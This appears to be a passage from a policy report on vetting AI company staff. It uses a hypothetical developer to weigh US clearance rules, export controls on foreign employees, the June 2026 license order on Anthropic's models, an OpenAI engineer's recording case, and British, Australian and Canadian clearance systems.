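An applicant's right to confront witnesses has limits. The government can rely on a confidential informant if revealing the informant's identity would substantially harm the national interest, and it can use classified documents that the applicant may not read. In either case, the applicant gets only a summary, and the head of the department must personally review the case before denying the clearance.

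The process also doesn't cover the withdrawal of an interim clearance, or access to compartmented information and special access programs, which agencies handle through other procedures. An AI engineer whose project needed compartmented information could therefore have weaker rights than one who only needed a Top Secret clearance.

An employer can also effectively end the case by ending the applicant's need for access. The process normally stops at that point, unless a hearing has begun or a judge has already decided. If the example developer received a statement of reasons about one of its engineers, it could move her back to commercial work. She would keep her job, but the allegations would remain unanswered and might come up again if another employer nominated her.

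### What denial figures can show

In the 2010s, the Director of National Intelligence gave Congress clearance denial rates for several intelligence agencies, and most were below 10 percent. These agencies are stricter than most of the government, so the rate for ordinary defense contractors is probably lower.

At a denial rate of 5 percent, the example developer would lose 12 of its 240 applicants, and at 10 percent it would lose 24. Both losses are small compared with the 160 people in the same roles who could not apply because they are not US citizens.

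The average denial rate for all applicants may not apply to AI engineers, however. In the decisions that DOHA publishes, the most common problem is financial, usually unpaid debts or taxes. Highly paid engineers are less likely to have unpaid debts, so an AI developer could have a lower denial rate on finances than the average contractor. It could have a higher one on foreign influence, because its engineers may be more likely than the average defense worker to have foreign relatives or colleagues. They may also be more likely to have used drugs recently.

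DOHA's decisions are also a poor sample of all applicants whose eligibility is questioned. They leave out people whom DCSA approved after asking for more information, people who gave up when the statement of reasons arrived, and people whose employers reassigned them. Financial cases may be overrepresented, since someone with debts can pay them off in the months before a hearing and so has a reason to keep contesting the case, while an engineer with parents in China can change less about her situation.

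### People who never apply

A low denial rate would not prove that the criteria let capable technologists through. Some people read the questionnaire and decide against applying.

Suppose 24 of the example developer's 240 citizens refuse to apply because they don't want to give up marijuana or list their foreign friends, and another 12 withdraw partway. Adjudicators decide the remaining 204 cases and deny four. The official denial rate would be 2 percent, but 40 of the 240 people, or one in six, would not have a clearance.

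Elon Musk's case illustrates the difference. He smoked marijuana in a filmed interview in 2018 but still holds a Top Secret clearance. In December 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that lawyers had advised SpaceX's leaders not to seek higher access for him, partly because he would have to answer questions about drug use and foreign contacts. If so, the clearance criteria limited what the head of a major contractor could know about his own company's work without producing a denial that statistics would count.

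The best recent research on applicants' experience suggests that the process puts people off. *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier RAND research, interviews with government experts, industry listening sessions and a review of official websites. It finds that confusing and inconsistent guidance can discourage qualified applicants and send them to unreliable sources, which reinforce misconceptions. These methods can show how applicants are discouraged but not how many are, which would require a survey of people who considered applying and didn't.

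The remedy depends on why people stay away. Accurate information is enough for an engineer who wrongly thinks that therapy disqualifies her, and Walsh and colleagues published a plain-language summary of the guidelines and a list of common misconceptions to correct such mistakes. Clearer guidance won't change the mind of someone who understands the rules and doesn't want to stop using marijuana. ClearanceJobs notes that the president could amend SEAD 4 to exclude marijuana use, but the Bond Amendment is a statute, so an executive order alone could not allow agencies to clear people who use the drug unlawfully.

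## Foreign-born researchers and foreign nationals

The government normally clears only US citizens, so the 160 noncitizens in the example developer's top two groups would not reach an adjudicator, even with spotless records. Many of their colleagues were born abroad but have become citizens, and they can be cleared. Public argument about "foreign" researchers often fails to distinguish noncitizens from naturalized citizens. Export law adds to the confusion by classifying researchers differently.

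### Four legal positions

| Status | US clearance | Export law | Ban on citizenship discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen | Eligible, but adjudicators weigh foreign ties | Not a foreign person | Protected |
| Citizen of the US and another country | Eligible, but must disclose the other citizenship | Not a foreign person | Protected |
| Permanent resident (green card holder) | Not eligible | Not a foreign person | Protected, unless she delays applying for citizenship |
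| Visa holder | Not eligible | Foreign person | Not protected |

The government will not clear permanent residents to read Secret documents, but their employers can give them export-controlled technology without a license, just as they could a U.S. citizen. The same is largely true of refugees and people granted asylum.

The same thirteen guidelines apply to naturalized citizens as to anyone else, but foreign influence is likely to be the main issue in their cases. The appeal board for contractors' cases has held that an applicant with close relatives in a hostile country has a very heavy burden of persuasion. Judges consider whether that country spies on the United States and how it treats its own people, because a state that jails people without trial can easily threaten an applicant's parents. Long residence in the United States, property there, and a spouse and children who are citizens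 help show strong ties to the country.

Until 2008, the intelligence agencies' rules for compartmented information normally required an applicant's immediate family to be US citizens too. The agencies now judge instead whether a foreign power could put pressure on the applicant's relatives.

### Why a clearance requires citizenship

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, limits clearances to U.S. citizens whose personal history affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States. A foreign citizen may owe legal duties to another state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Investigators also need records and witnesses, and they cannot ask Chinese police for help.

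Naturalization doesn't remove these difficulties, since a new citizen still has the same family abroad. But the government weighs each citizen's foreign ties individually, whereas it excludes noncitizens without considering theirs. That rule is easy to apply, but it excludes many people who pose no threat.

There is one narrow exception. A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) lets a noncitizen see specified classified information for a specific contract. Under the executive order and the federal rule for contractors, three conditions apply:

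- She has an unusual skill that the contract urgently needs, and no suitable citizen is readily available.
- Investigators can adequately cover the last ten years of her life.
- The United States would be willing to release the information to her country of citizenship.

A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) allows access to classified information only up to the Secret level. It doesn't allow access to Restricted Data, intelligence information or communications security material, and the holder cannot use it for another project.

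A British engineer who designed part of the example developer's model might therefore get an LAA to fix a fault on a Navy network. The LAA would not let her help test whether the model reveals nuclear weapon designs, or read an intelligence report about spies targeting her own employer. A Chinese engineer has almost no chance of getting an LAA, because US officials would have to be willing to release the information he would see to China.

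### What the workforce figures count

Frontier AI developers don't publish their employees' citizenship, so outsiders can't tell how many employees a clearance requirement would exclude. Most of the available figures don't measure the citizenship of these employees.

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure includes naturalized citizens, who can hold clearances, and apparently Americans who took a degree abroad, so at most it suggests an upper limit on the share of noncitizens. It also doesn't cover the administrators and security staff who may control access to model weights.

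MacroPolo, a think tank, classified researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they took their first degree. Among top researchers working at US institutions, the share who took that degree in China rose from 27 percent in 2019 to 38 percent in 2022. Among top researchers worldwide, it rose from 29 percent to 47 percent. Just Security reports a rise from 29 percent to 38 percent over five years, which appears to mix the two series. Neither series shows citizenship, and someone who graduated in China and moved to California 20 years ago may well be a US citizen.

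Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has given the closest thing to a company figure. At an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026, she estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens and that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, according to Infobae. She was arguing for faster naturalization, and the article doesn't include the basis for her estimates. The assumption that 40 percent of the example developer's core staff are noncitizens is plausible on this evidence, but the true share could be much lower or higher.

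### Deemed exports

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the export of civilian technology with military uses. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Lawyers call this a deemed export.

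Suppose an engineer was born in China, became a Canadian citizen and joined a San Francisco developer on a work visa. Under the EAR, sharing controlled technology with her counts as an export to Canada. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military technology, it also counts as an export to China, because those rules apply to every citizenship she has held.

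A company needs a deemed-export license only if the regulations control the particular technology for the country concerned. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have controlled the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. A visa holder therefore doesn't normally need a license just to work with weights. However, Just Security points out that a model's answers could release controlled information to whoever is testing its knowledge of biological or cyber weapons.

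### The June 2026 license requirement

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His letter, as printed in News Times (2026), expressly covered deemed exports, so it applied even to foreign persons on Anthropic's staff using the models in the company's offices.

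Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called the technique narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised concerns about the safeguards and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

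The government then lifted the license requirement in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick dropped it for Mythos 5 when the users were on a list of approved organizations, foreign employees of those organizations, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 30, he withdrew it for both models. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

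Anthropic's foreign employees thus needed a license for Mythos 5 for 14 days and for Fable 5 for 18 days. The June 26 letter restored their access as a group. It mentioned safeguards against diversion, but the passages Axios quotes do not make access conditional on vetting individuals.

The order may not have required every noncitizen to lose access. The letter used the term "foreign person," which excludes permanent residents under the EAR. Anthropic, however, described the order as covering any "foreign national," and Fortune (2026) wrote that it reached the company's "non-citizen employees." Under the EAR definition, an engineer with a green card could have kept working. Anthropic did not say in its statement how it treated permanent residents.

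The legal basis was also questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the government had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Three official opinions since 2009 had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

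These objections are stronger for customers, who get answers to their questions without seeing the weights, than for staff. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving an employee direct access to the weights probably is a release of technology. The government would have a better legal case for a new order limited to people who handle weights, and that order would apply only to developers' own employees.

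Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and that the law required no such review. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now know the government has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow its voluntary process for new releases.

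### Technology control plans

Companies that make chips or aircraft have employed foreign engineers under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see which technology and how the company keeps it from everyone else. Just Security lists what the Commerce Department looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

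An AI developer would have to adapt the usual template. A chip company can log who opens a controlled file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Most employees would never encounter controlled information, so the company could limit the restrictions to a few projects.

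The article takes its approach to screening people from section 126.18 of the ITAR, under which nationality alone does not bar access to military technology. Companies can satisfy the section by screening employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties, or continuing contact with their agents or citizens. The section covers approved foreign companies that share technology with employees of other nationalities, so an American developer could copy the screening questions but could not rely on the exemption.

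The ITAR screen for foreign contacts can count against employees who have family in a listed country. China is listed, so an employee's regular calls to her parents there would count as continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Substantive contacts create a presumption that she is a risk, but she has a chance to explain them, which she would not have under a citizenship rule.

Some visa holders will still need a license. Each application covers one person and includes her resume, and the company must keep her away from the controlled work until the government decides. License exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Under the stricter ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for them. Because a company can't always predict whether a model's answer will count as military technology, Just Security suggests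 keeping Chinese citizens out of tests designed to draw out information about weapons, while letting them use the models for other work.

### What discrimination law allows

A developer that hired only citizens would probably break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum, and permanent residents who apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. An employer may require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, as when a contract needs cleared staff. A company's own concern about the security of its model weights does not qualify.

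The act doesn't protect visa holders, but other laws do. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, so a company that rejected Chinese applicants while hiring British ones on the same visa would risk liability. Federal courts in California have also let noncitizens sue private employers under the Civil Rights Act of 1866.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 has a national security exception for jobs subject to a security program under a statute or executive order. An engineer who cannot get a clearance has no claim under the act if she loses a job that requires one. A company's own questionnaire is not such a program, so the exception does not cover decisions based only on that questionnaire.

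Employers can easily break these rules by misreading export law. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had told applicants it could hire only citizens and permanent residents under export law. The department pointed out that refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons under that law either. SpaceX denied discriminating, and the government dropped the case in 2025 before any ruling on the merits.

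The ban on citizenship discrimination covers hiring and firing more clearly than it covers assignments within a company. A developer might therefore be able to move a permanent resident to a job without access to model weights, even if it could not have refused to hire her. The ban on national origin discrimination does cover assignments. The safest course is to ask everyone in a sensitive role, including people born in the United States, about foreign travel and contacts.

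### The Alfozan case

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026, is a Saudi citizen and a U.S. permanent resident. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, and is presumed innocent.

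Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'* summarizes the criminal complaint, which alleges that OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in a room for confidential meetings. Investigators believe the engineer installed it on September 28, two days before staff found it.

In a later filing, prosecutors said the engineer had more than 160 hours of recordings and had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, he began recording well before the date in the complaint. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reports that prosecutors also accused him of photographing a confidential agreement and searching for details of OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry. His lawyers said the government had shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence,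 and portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer.

Prosecutors had earlier stressed his ties to Saudi Arabia. A member of the royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project there, according to a court memo described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He had also traveled to the country 20 times in five years, according to a filing by his lawyers cited in Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. None of this is a crime, and many immigrants visit home often.

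The government has since softened its position. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On November 24 Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* also reports. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

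Whatever the verdict, his case shows that the existing rules are poorly coordinated. As a permanent resident since 2020, he could not have held a clearance. But he was not a foreign person under export law, so OpenAI could have given him controlled technology without a license, and the June letter's definition would not have covered him. The ITAR screen for substantive contacts would probably not have flagged his travel either, because Saudi Arabia is not among the countries that trigger its presumption of risk.

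His lawyers say he was close to becoming a US citizen. Once he was a citizen, he could have been nominated for a clearance, and an investigator would have asked about the trips and the royal contact. But OpenAI would have had no reason to nominate a product engineer who did no classified work. The company says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A security sweep of the room found the recorder, and regular sweeps would work equally well against US-born employees.

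### Citizens-only hiring or vetted access

The arrest revived calls for AI companies to focus on hiring Americans. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire made the case on X the day after the charges became public. Parts of the government have moved in the same direction. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, listed Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China among the department's concerns about the company. Just Security cites a report that officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models before industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

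The best argument for a citizenship rule is that a foreign government can influence its own citizens in ways an American employer can't detect or stop. It can threaten their families, refuse to renew their passports or offer them prestigious jobs at home. Background checks are weakest in the countries where this is most likely, and a citizenship rule doesn't require anyone to guess which engineers are under pressure.

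Threats to relatives work just as well on naturalized citizens as on noncitizens, and bribes can work on anyone. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were born in the United States and held high-level clearances. Excluding noncitizens would also drive valuable researchers elsewhere. China recruits AI researchers through programs such as Qiming, including some with no previous ties to the country, and a researcher denied access to the best models in San Francisco would have more reason to consider an offer.

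How much a citizenship rule would reduce the danger depends on whether noncitizens are more likely than citizens to become malicious insiders, and by how much, which nobody knows. Suppose the example developer replaced the 24 noncitizens among the 60 staff in its most sensitive roles with citizens. The expected number of malicious insiders in the group would fall by about 44 percent if noncitizens were three times as likely as citizens to become one, but would not change if both were equally likely. Infobae notes that arrests and convictions are rare compared with the number of foreign workers in American technology companies, but judging a citizenship rule would also require knowing the rate among Americans in similar jobs.

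Mulligan's proposed "fast track" to citizenship would deal with eligibility directly. A permanent resident normally waits five years before applying, and an engineer from India or China may first wait years for the green card. Existing law lets officials shorten the process for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security, but only for five people a year. A larger program would need an act of Congress.

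Critics can reasonably point out that naturalization doesn't change who might put pressure on an engineer. It would only make her eligible to be investigated for a clearance, and an adjudicator could still refuse her because of her foreign ties. A fast track to citizenship would be more worrying if companies or officials treated citizenship as proof of trustworthiness and skipped the investigation.

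Both sides have commercial interests. Anduril sells weapons and already needs many employees who can work under clearance and arms-export rules, while OpenAI competes for researchers worldwide. The existing citizenship rule is tolerable for classified contracts, because these involve few people and companies can usually find citizens to do the work. For unclassified weights, the case for vetting everyone with dangerous access, regardless of citizenship, is stronger, because a citizenship rule would remove so many of the people who already do the work and leave the remaining citizens unvetted.

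### The example developer's 160 noncitizens

If half of the 160 were permanent residents and half held visas, with 20 Chinese citizens among the visa holders and each group spread evenly across the roles, the rules would affect the groups very differently.

| Rule | Effect on the 160 |
|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance for everyone in the top two groups | All 160 lose access |
| A license requirement like that of June 12, applied to the company's models | The 80 visa holders lose access until the government grants licenses or relents |
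| Ordinary deemed-export rules with a control plan | Only visa holders whose work would reveal controlled technology need licenses |
| Vetting by role, regardless of citizenship | The 24 who can move weights or disable safeguards go through the same vetting as the 36 citizens who can |

A clearance requirement limited to the 60 most sensitive staff would still make staffing difficult. At nine people per machine room, the 36 who are citizens could staff four rooms. If the company had six rooms, it would have to find 18 more citizens and get them cleared.

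Vetting by role would cover the 100 people who control the weights and safeguards or know the best training method. Of these, 40 would be noncitizens if the training team had the usual share of noncitizens. The company could start asking all 100 about their foreign contacts and travel without waiting for a sponsor.

The 20 Chinese citizens would be the most restricted under almost any of these rules. They could not realistically get LAAs, and they would need individual licenses where a British colleague might qualify for an exception. A control plan like Just Security's would keep them out of the weapons-related tests. Three of them would be among the 60 people who can move weights or disable safeguards. With no license requirement in force for the weights, those three could lawfully keep that access, so the company would have to decide from their individual circumstances whether they should.

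## Allied vetting systems and recognition across borders

Some of the example developer's 160 noncitizens may already hold a clearance from another government. A British engineer, for example, can hold a British clearance for Top Secret information and still be ineligible for an American one. She cannot take her British clearance from employer to employer as she could a professional license, and it may help her in the United States only if the British government confirms it to the American government for a stated purpose.

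### The United Kingdom

Britain has two main clearances. A Security Check (SC) allows regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular access to Top Secret material. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), a government body, investigates applicants for both. According to the UK government's *National security vetting*, an SC includes checks of criminal, credit and Security Service (MI5) records, with an interview only in exceptional cases. DV always adds a detailed interview, further enquiries that include interviews with referees, and a full review of the applicant's finances, including those shared with a spouse or partner. The listed checks do not include a polygraph.

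Unlike American clearances, British ones can be required for posts that involve no classified information, if the holder could do as much damage as someone with access to it. Many engineers who can copy model weights would fit that description. But the requirement for an SC or DV has to come from the government department responsible for the post, and no department is responsible for ordinary posts at a private AI developer. A London developer therefore has much the same difficulty as a Californian one in getting the government to vet the people who control its weights.

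A company with defense work can sponsor its own staff if it holds a facility clearance or a separate accreditation for personnel security. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) requires a company seeking the accreditation to have at least 20 cleared people, or to forecast reaching that number within three years. The company also needs an existing contract with the Ministry of Defence, a foreign equivalent, a subcontractor of either, or an international defense organization. A developer with five people in London on a defense project would probably have to arrange their vetting through the government instead.

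British vetting differs most from American vetting in who is eligible. Britain has no general rule limiting SC or DV to its own citizens, although it reserves some posts for them, notably in the intelligence agencies. Departments pay more attention to residence, because investigators need records to check. They commonly look for about five years in the country for SC and ten for DV, with some discretion. An Indian engineer who has lived in London for six years could therefore get SC for a British government project, whereas six years in San Francisco on a work visa would not make her eligible for an ordinary Secret clearance on an American one.

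Britain has stricter vetting rules for access to international classified information than for access to its own. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), officials will consider vetting a non-British contractor for international work only if the contract is with NATO, the employer is based in the UK, and the person has lived in the UK continuously for the past five years.

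Current British vetting times are hard to establish. UKSV used to aim to complete 85 percent of routine SC cases and lower-level Counter Terrorist Checks within 25 days, and 85 percent of routine DV cases within 95 days. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV had missed both targets in every month since August 2021. In September 2022, UKSV completed only 15 percent of the SC and Counter Terrorist cases on time. Official guidance for employers in 2021 was to allow at least a month for SC and three to six months for DV.

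Performance has probably improved, but ministers don't publish the figures that would show by how much. *Vetting* (Jarvis, 2025), a Cabinet Office minister's parliamentary answer from November 2025, states that UKSV was meeting its targets but doesn't give the average times requested. In *Defence* (Jarvis, 2026), he repeated the claim the following April and declined to disclose detailed performance data. His earlier answer mentioned that officials regularly review the targets, so meeting them today doesn't prove that UKSV finishes 85 percent of DV cases within 95 days. The old 95-day target also can't be compared directly with the American contractors' average of 243 days, because it doesn't reflect how long the slowest 15 percent of cases take.

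### Australia and Canada

Australia uses Negative Vetting 1 to clear people for information up to Secret and Negative Vetting 2 for information up to Top Secret. A higher clearance, Top Secret–Privileged Access (TS-PA), covers the most sensitive intelligence and capabilities and is replacing the older Positive Vetting level. A vetting agency in the Department of Defence handles the lower levels. ASIO, the domestic security service, handles TS-PA under powers Parliament gave it in 2023, and its process includes a psychological assessment. Ministers defended the change partly as a way to keep the confidence of allies that share secrets with Australia.

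Australian companies usually get their staff cleared by joining the Defence Industry Security Program. Applicants must normally be citizens with backgrounds that investigators can check. A sponsoring agency can waive the citizenship rule for an exceptional need, but the waiver covers only one role. In recent years the defense agency's benchmarks have been 70 working days for Negative Vetting 1 and 100 for Negative Vetting 2, though these, like the British targets, are not averages.

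Canada's procurement department runs a Contract Security Program, which companies can join only if a government department or an approved contractor sponsors them. Staff first go through a reliability check, which includes verifying their identity and criminal record. For Secret and Top Secret clearances, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service then assesses the applicant's loyalty. Canadian policy doesn't limit clearances to citizens, although particular contracts or access to a foreign government's information can be restricted to them. Officials need about ten years of verifiable history, so a researcher who has recently lived in several countries can wait much longer than the program's target times.

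| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance for Secret | Security Check | Negative Vetting 1 | Secret |
| Clearance for Top Secret | Developed Vetting | Negative Vetting 2, or TS-PA for the most sensitive material | Top Secret |
| Noncitizens | Eligible for many posts, subject to residence | Only with a waiver for the role | Eligible, unless the contract or information requires citizenship |
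| Formal review, Secret | 10 years, or 7 if the contractor has no facility clearance | 10 years | 10 years |
| Formal review, Top Secret | 7 years | 7 years for Negative Vetting 2 | 5 years |

These intervals are upper limits, and a British department can set a shorter one for staff who work without close supervision. The United States has largely replaced periodic reviews with continuous vetting. An American official who accepts a British clearance may therefore be relying on a six-year-old investigation, plus whatever the holder and her employer have reported since.

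### What one government accepts from another

Governments share classified information under agreements that commit each side to protect the other's secrets to an agreed standard. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) listed eight general security agreements, with Japan and seven European countries. Britain has also shared secrets with the United States, Australia and Canada for decades, but the list omitted these countries because it excluded defense arrangements, which the Ministry of Defence negotiates separately.

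These agreements let one government rely on another's vetting, which officials confirm with each other. NATO rules, for example, require governments to confirm a person's clearance through official channels, and let the person carry the confirmation only in exceptional circumstances. Similarly, Britain issues no facility clearance certificate that a company could show to foreign customers, so the foreign contracting authority has to ask the British government.

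The assurance also depends on a confirmed need. Britain refuses to vet people speculatively, to a higher level than the work requires, or for purposes outside its international agreements. An engineer who only hopes to work on an American project next year can't ask for DV on that basis.

A "NATO clearance" similarly relies on national vetting rather than a separate NATO investigation. British staff need a valid SC or DV, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The clearance covers NATO's information but not the member states' own secrets. Britain could vet a French engineer with six years' residence in London for a NATO contract, but this would not qualify her to see information that the United States had released only to Britain.

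Contractors who need to discuss classified information at a foreign site usually need a visit request. The company's security officer sends the form to the national authorities, who pass it to their counterparts in the host country to approve or refuse. British companies should generally allow 20 working days. An office in the UK government's Industry Security Assurance Centre processes these requests for cleared British contractors going abroad and for foreign nationals visiting cleared sites in Britain.

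A confirmation shows the other government that a clearance exists, but not what is in the file behind it. For example, UKSV advised against giving DV to Peter Mandelson, who was to become ambassador to the United States, but Britain's Foreign Office cleared him anyway (Paul, *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*). Confirmation that he held DV would not have revealed the disagreement. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government has since suspended all departments' right to overrule UKSV while Sir Adrian Fulford reviews the vetting system.

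### A British researcher joins a project in California

Suppose a British researcher who holds DV at the example developer's London office is to join a project in California. If the project concerns the company's commercial model, her DV has no formal role, because neither government has to clear her. She needs a visa, and the company has to check export rules. The developer may reasonably see the DV as a point in her favor, but it doesn't receive the investigation file, so it can't tell what the investigators found or how close the decision was.

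If the project is classified, her DV matters, and the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The American agency that controls the information decides whether it can release it to the United Kingdom. The company obtains any export approval it needs.
2. The London office's security officer submits a visit request with her name, the site, the dates and the purpose.
3. The British authorities confirm her DV, and the American authorities approve or reject the visit.
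4. The California site confirms that she needs the information, briefs her on its rules, and prepares a technology control plan to keep her away from everything else.

This route assumes the London office is itself a cleared contractor. If she got her DV in an earlier government job, the office would first have to check whether the clearance was still valid and whether UKSV would transfer it.

When a British employee with Developed Vetting (DV) clearance works in the United States, American investigators can rely on the British investigation. They don't have to interview her old colleagues or wait for her to complete an SF-86. She would generally need a new approval to move to another site or project, and separate permission to access compartmented information. If her DV came up for renewal while she was in California, she would normally have to return to Britain for the interview.

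Her nationality still bars her from some of the work. American agencies mark certain intelligence "NOFORN," meaning that nobody may release it to foreign nationals without permission from the agency that produced it. A higher British clearance would make no difference. Other documents carry markings that permit release to Britain or to a group of allies. Restricted Data about nuclear weapons can reach British staff only under a separate agreement. Allies have similar rules. Australia marks some documents for Australian citizens only, and according to British guidance, access to a partner's Top Secret information will probably be limited to people without a third country's nationality. A British researcher who also holds an Irish passport could therefore have difficulty getting access.

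NOFORN could be especially awkward for an AI project. If engineers fine-tuned a model on NOFORN reports, its answers could reveal their contents, so a British researcher brought over to improve the model might be barred from querying it. The project could keep a second copy trained only on information released to Britain, but someone would have to pay for it and keep the two versions consistent.

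A permanent move could reduce her access. As a visitor with a British assurance, she might see Top Secret information that the United States had released to Britain. If she joined the California company's payroll, her British employer would have to report her departure, and she would probably no longer have a reason to hold DV. As a noncitizen, she could get at most a Limited Access Authorization from the United States, which stops at Secret. If she also held US citizenship, she could apply for an American clearance, and her nationality would no longer bar her from NOFORN material.

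### What AUKUS has changed

AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, covers joint work on advanced technologies, including AI, as well as its better-known plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. So far it has affected companies mainly through export licensing. Since September 2024 an exemption from American arms-export rules has let approved organizations in the three countries exchange many military technologies without a license for each transfer. Australia and Britain made matching changes, and all three governments kept some technologies outside the arrangement.

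The export exemption could spare the British researcher a delay if her project involved unclassified military technology and her employer was an approved user. It would not give her an American clearance or oblige an agency to release a report to her. The exemption did not create a common AUKUS clearance, and the usual security requirements still apply to classified items. Canada is not a member of AUKUS, but Canadian companies have long had a separate, narrower exemption.

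### AI institutes and an allied vetting pool

In April 2024 the American and British governments agreed to explore staff exchanges between their AI institutes, and a technology memorandum they signed in September 2025 listed such exchanges among its aims. The United States reportedly suspended work on the wider technology deal that December. As announced, neither agreement grants mutual recognition of clearances, though governments may have unpublished arrangements.

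Many exchange staff may have no clearance for the other government to recognize. Job advertisements for Britain's AI Security Institute have required the basic pre-employment check and stated a strong preference for people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. Only some roles needed higher clearances. Under UK government guidance, neither check gives access to another country's information at Confidential or above. The institute would have to get evaluators with only these checks a Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV) clearance before sending them to see classified test results in Washington.

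Governments in an allied vetting pool would each vet AI staff to a shared standard and accept one another's results. This would save the most effort for people who work on several countries' projects, and it might let smaller AI institutes use experts another government has already vetted.

Reciprocity has a discouraging record even inside the United States, where many of the agencies that GAO surveyed distrust each other's vetting although they all follow the same guidelines. In an allied pool, agencies would have to accept decisions made under different rules, sometimes about people who are not citizens of the country that vetted them. Every member would also be exposed to the mistakes of the least careful one. British authorities depend heavily on employers to report problems after a clearance is granted, and they would not automatically receive American continuous vetting alerts. The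 pool would therefore have to require members to warn each other promptly when they suspend someone's clearance.

Limiting the pool to citizens of member countries would also limit its benefits. If 20 of the example developer's 160 noncitizens were British, Australian or Canadian, spread evenly across the roles, a pool open only to citizens of those countries and the United States would help at most those 20, including three of the 24 who can move weights or disable safeguards. The other 140 would still be excluded. Accepting a British SC held by an Indian citizen would help more of them, but the United States would then be trusting an ally to judge people whom it won't consider for its own clearances.

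NATO offers a better precedent than American reciprocity because its members have relied on each other's vetting for decades. This works partly because each government generally vets its own citizens and members mark information for sharing from the start. An AI version could begin with a joint program to test models for dangerous capabilities. If the governments agreed in advance which results every member could see, a shared register of cleared evaluators could replace many separate visit requests. The register would save perhaps 20 working days per visit, but new evaluators would still wait months for their first clearance.

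A pool of this kind would not help developers decide whom to trust with unclassified weights. Britain confirms clearances only for classified work under its agreements with other governments. It would have to change that rule before it could even tell a California company whether a new hire's Developed Vetting (DV) clearance was still valid.

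## Nuclear and other vetting programs as models

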